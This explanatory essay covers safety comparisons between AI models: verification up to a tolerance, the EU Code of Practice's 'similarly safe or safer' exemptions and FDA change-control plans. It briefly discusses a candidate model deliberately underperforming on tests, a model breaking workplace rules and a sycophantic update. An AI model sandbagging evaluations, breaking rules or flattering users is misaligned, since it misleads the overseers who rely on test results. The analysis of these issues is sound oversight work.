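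The shop could use such bounds to compare two assistants. If the incumbent's pass probability is between 0.90 and 0.98 and the candidate's is between 0.95 and 0.97, the candidate's can be lower by at most 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. The candidate therefore refines the incumbent up to a tolerance of 0.03 on that test, and this conclusion has no sampling error.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the program on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method did. Long replies are harder to certify as safe. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, the most probable reply has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, and the thousand most probable replies together cover less than 3% of the total probability.

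To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and report a confidence interval, so their guarantee is exact over replies but statistical over prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) says that existing approaches to verifying language models rely mainly on probing and testing. Its own method for comparing two models is also a statistical test up to a tolerance.

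### The proved claim and the intended one

The proof shows that the refund network grants every valid refund. The network also grants a refund of £110 on day 30, with a score of 0.8, which is above the shop's limit. The proof doesn't rule this out because the engineers left out the requirement to refuse requests above the limit when they wrote down the shop's rule. Testing a single request for £110 exposes the omission, but checking the proof again would not.

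The same gap between what somebody has proved and what users want can appear with each method:

| Proved claim | Claim that users want |
| --- | --- |
| Every classifier in the region labels at least 80% of a sample of comments correctly | Future versions will still recognise hate speech |
| A pruned network's outputs stay close to the original's when certain pixels change | The pruned network is safe to use in place of the original |
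| A model's reply to one prompt passes a fixed rule with probability at least 0.99 | The assistant doesn't give dangerous advice |

Teuber and colleagues write that specifying what a network should do is a difficult problem, at most partly solved. Differential verification avoids some of the difficulty by using the incumbent as the specification, but a candidate can inherit the incumbent's faults.

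Harm in open-ended text is especially hard to specify. Suppose the engineers forbid any reply that contains "mix bleach with vinegar". The rule rejects the warning "Never mix bleach with vinegar" and permits "Add some vinegar to the bleach", so proving that the assistant obeys it would not protect customers. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees apply only to the rule the evaluator chooses. The rule can be another language model acting as a judge, if it always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but the judge's mistakes then count as correct verdicts in the proof.

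Tests can reveal these problems before anyone spends time on a proof. The engineers can collect replies that staff consider safe or dangerous and check whether the formal rule classifies them the same way. They can also test for harms that the rule doesn't mention. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson recommend turning requirements into both tests and mathematical properties, which takes knowledge of how people will use the system. They note that for a self-driving car, coping with changes in the weather matters more than coping with changes in image contrast, even though contrast is easier to describe mathematically.

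Tests also help when a proof fails, because the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose. ReluDiff then tests a fixed number of individual inputs, and a single violation proves the property false. If it finds none, it divides the input region and tries the proof again.

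## How developers and regulators use comparisons with earlier models

Developers can't yet prove refinement for large chat models, so they have to compare models in some other way if they want to build on an earlier model's safety assessment. In the European Union, the result of that comparison can change a developer's obligations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, eases several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

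The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, which means the large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume companies following the Code comply with the Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The online shop only buys its model, so these duties fall on the company that supplies it.

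### "Similarly safe or safer"

The rule is in Appendix 2 of the chapter, whose text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. It applies to one systemic risk at a time. The developer first needs a safe reference model for that risk, which has to meet three requirements:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has received a report on it.
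- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For other companies' models, it assumes it if the developer has everything that a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions of its own:

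- After a fresh search for risks, the developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight but state-of-the-art benchmarks, all its scores are at or below the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks have to cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
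- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has risen.

A model that meets these conditions is exempt from the following duties:

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
| --- | --- |
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | for each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
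| After release, give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | for each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months (for a developer's most capable models) | only if the model is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report on the model, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | if the model is similarly safe or safer |
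| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | only if all the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

These exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny. The developer still has to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and monitor the model after release. It must also send the AI Office a report and justify in it how both models meet the conditions. CSET criticises the limits on publication because they leave the public with little to examine unless a model might pose more risk than those already on the EU market.

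Developers can prepare for the rule by using a template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The template is for companies that follow the Code and has a section on similarly safe or safer models.

### The suite and the tolerance

The condition on scores is a form of refinement up to a tolerance. Let s_i(M) be model M's score on benchmark i, and let m_i be the margin allowed on that benchmark. The condition is

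s_i(candidate) ≤ s_i(reference) + m_i for every benchmark i.

This inequality is the reverse of the earlier one for pass rates because a higher score here means greater risk. A model that is better at finding security holes in software is more dangerous if misused. The Code doesn't specify the benchmarks or the margins, so the developer has to choose both and justify them to the AI Office.

Equal scores don't imply refinement, because two models that can each carry out 40 of 100 simulated attacks may succeed at different ones.

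Some margin is unavoidable because a candidate exactly as capable as the reference model will, by chance, score higher on about half the benchmarks. With ten benchmarks, independent results and no margin, such a candidate would meet the condition only about one time in 1,000.

But "margin of error" is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer may ignore any increase that might be due to chance. This would be the no-detected-harm rule, which becomes more lenient as the developer tests less.

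The Code also requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, which fits a non-inferiority test better. If the candidate and the reference model can each carry out 40% of attacks, a test with a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence would need about 7,400 attacks per model to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing. Running both models on the same attacks would reduce this number, but it could still be large for a benchmark meant to be lightweight.

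Failing the Code's comparison has milder consequences than failing a non-inferiority test did in the release decisions discussed earlier, where the candidate was not released. Here the candidate only loses its exemptions, and the developer can still release it after meeting the full set of duties. A strict tolerance is therefore easier to defend, because failing it leads only to extra testing and reporting.

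Poor testing of the candidate makes it look safer. If bad prompts or missing tools reduce its measured score from 50% to 38%, it passes against a reference model that scores 40%. A candidate that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms would benefit in the same way. The Code addresses both problems by applying its general evaluation rules to the benchmarks. These rules require developers to draw out a model's full abilities with state-of-the-art methods and to minimise the risk of deception, but they don't establish how well anyone can do this for a model that hides its abilities.

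### Whether the relation carries over along a chain

The relation "similarly safe" is not a preorder, because it isn't transitive. If model B is similarly safe to model A, and model C is similarly safe to model B, C may still not be similarly safe to A. The margins on the scores can add up, and so can the minor increases that the developer disregarded at each step.

This matters only if B can serve as a reference model for C, and the Code is unclear about that. A reference model released after the chapter's publication must have gone through the full risk assessment. B's developer carried out the assessment without outside evaluators. The passage that requires outside evaluators makes an exception for similarly safe models, so B's assessment could count as complete. But if a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full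 assessment for models that depended on it. This wording suggests that B's assessment was incomplete.

If B doesn't qualify, every comparison is with a model that has no such gaps, so losses can't build up over a series of releases. A developer can avoid the question by comparing every new model with A.

The relation also differs from refinement because it depends on what the developer knows. Whether one model refines another is a fact about the two models. Whether a model is similarly safe depends on which scenarios the developer foresees and which differences it has noticed, so the status can lapse even if neither model has changed. For example, researchers might find a new way to make the reference model help with cyberattacks. If the reference model loses its status as a result, the developer has six months to find another one or to start meeting all the Code's duties for the newer model.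 (Evidence that the newer model is itself unsafe triggers other duties, including an updated risk assessment, without that six-month allowance.)

Under a definition based on known differences, a developer could benefit from not looking for them. The requirements to search for risks afresh and to know the reference model well limit this incentive. A company with only chat access to a competitor's model could compare its own model's scores with the competitor's, but would find it hard to show that it knew enough about the competing model's safeguards.

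### What the scores leave out

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) warns that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model with modest general scores can still have dangerous tendencies. Fixed benchmarks can also miss unforeseen harms, and experts may find ways around them, so Vanschoren recommends adding red-teaming and monitoring after release. The study is about deciding which models carry systemic risk, but its criticism of benchmarks applies equally to comparisons between models.

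Suppose two models can each write working attack code for 40% of known security holes when testers push them as hard as possible. In ordinary use, one refuses 99% of requests for such code and the other refuses 60%. Their capability scores are the same, so the second model can count as riskier under the Code only through the condition on known differences in tendencies and safeguards.

In the workplace scenarios of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke rules more than three times as often as GPT-5.1. A benchmark that measures only whether a model can do a task would miss this difference, so developers also have to test how a model tends to behave.

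The condition on scenarios covers changes in how people can use a model. Giving a model permission to run commands unattended can create a new way to cause harm, even if its scores on written questions stay the same. The Code treats versions with different tools or safeguards as separate models in a comparison, so an assessment of one version doesn't automatically cover another.

Both conditions require judgement that a benchmark score can't replace. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update came before the Code, but a developer in the same position today would have to decide whether such a remark counts as a known difference in the model's tendencies, and whether that difference bears on a systemic risk such as large-scale manipulation.

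### Changes declared in advance

Regulators can also review a change before the developer makes it. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those that companies use in recruitment. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, there is an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. (The page still shows the wording from before the Digital Omnibus, a later law that amends this article, so some details may have changed.)

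According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the assessment must have covered these planned changes. The system counts as new if its purpose changes or if it gets a new software architecture that may affect compliance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a change of purpose can also make a system high-risk for the first time. For example, if the shop started using its customer-service assistant to select job applicants, its earlier comparisons would provide no evidence about whether it selects them fairly.

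US medical device law has a more detailed version of the same idea. Many devices reach the market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. Later changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally need another submission. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer can avoid this by getting a predetermined change control plan authorised along with the device. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unsafe device authorised by promising to fix it later.

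FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for AI software include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The testing methods include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes in advance. In a webinar on draft guidance for all devices, FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), officials stressed that a plan should list a few specific changes, not everything the manufacturer might do. Before making a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan describes the change and whether it has followed the plan's methods. If either answer is no, it will probably need a new submission.

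Suppose the FDA authorises a program that finds 90% of fractures on X-rays, with a plan that allows retraining as long as the program still finds at least 88% on new images. Its detection rate should then stay at or above 88%, apart from statistical error, however often the company retrains it. If the criterion were "at most two points worse than the previous version", ten retrainings could reduce the rate to 70%.

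The statute also prevents other companies from compounding such losses, because a new device must be compared with the version of the predicate that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. If a competitor's device may fall two percentage points short of its predicate, it must still find 88% of fractures. Using the retrained program, which now finds only 88% itself, as the predicate would have allowed 86%. A cleared device can still serve as the predicate for the next one, but the FDA reviews each device in the chain. The EU Code would be clearer if it specified as explicitly which versions can serve as reference models.

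*Where Did the Update Go?* argues that both the EU and the US rules presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer declared it would. This reading is a reason to develop tests such as the paper's declared change envelopes, but it is stronger than the text of either rule requires. The US rule, for instance, focuses on whether the device remains safe and effective after the change, and a device could meet its acceptance criteria even if its behaviour changed in cases that nobody had planned to affect.

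### The reference model's own flaws

Comparisons with earlier models save money and expert time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. If a developer offers five versions of a model and has to assess each for four risks, outside evaluators face 20 evaluations of about a month each. If four of those versions are smaller, weaker copies of a fully assessed flagship, testing them as thoroughly would probably reveal little, and the evaluators could spend the time on a model with new abilities. Vanschoren recommends tiered testing for a similar reason, with the most expensive evaluations reserved for models that are very capable or intended for high-risk uses.

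A reference model may also have a long record of real use. Millions of conversations can reveal problems that a finite suite missed, and this record is also evidence about how a close copy will behave. The evidence is weaker for harms that are rare or hard to notice.

The main objection to these comparisons is that a new model can inherit a flaw nobody found in the old one. Suppose the shop's incumbent gives dangerous advice about pool chemicals, and the suite contains no questions about them. If a candidate gives the same advice, comparing the two models will not reveal the flaw, however many prompts the engineers add on other subjects. Even a proof that the models behave identically would not show that the advice is dangerous.

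The same point follows from a simple inequality. Let h(M) be model M's harm rate for some risk. If an assessment shows that h(reference) ≤ b, and a comparison shows that h(candidate) ≤ h(reference) + ε, then

h(candidate) ≤ b + ε.

If the reference model's harm rate is below 0.6% and the candidate's is less than 0.5 percentage points higher, the candidate's rate is below 1.1%. If each of the first two claims has 95% confidence, the conclusion has at least 90%. The comparison establishes only the 0.5-point margin, so if nobody has measured the reference model's harm rate, the comparison puts no useful limit on the candidate's.

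Under the Code, a model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a reference even if it has not passed the Code's full assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act's rules. A new model could therefore be exempt from outside evaluation because it resembles an older model that outsiders never evaluated.

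The condition on scores limits the harm, because the new model can't be materially more capable than the old one. Newer flagship models usually score higher than those of mid-2025, so developers could rarely use such an old reference for them. But an old flaw can become more harmful without any increase in capability, for example if many more people use the new model or if attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

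Exempting a model from outside evaluation also removes a chance to discover flaws in its reference model. If evaluators found a serious problem in the candidate, the developer would have reason to check the older model for it too. A developer could keep most of the savings and some of that benefit by having outside evaluators fully test a random fifth of the exempt models. If ten exempt models had inherited the same flaw, there would be an 89% chance of testing at least one of them, though the evaluators would still have to look for that flaw.
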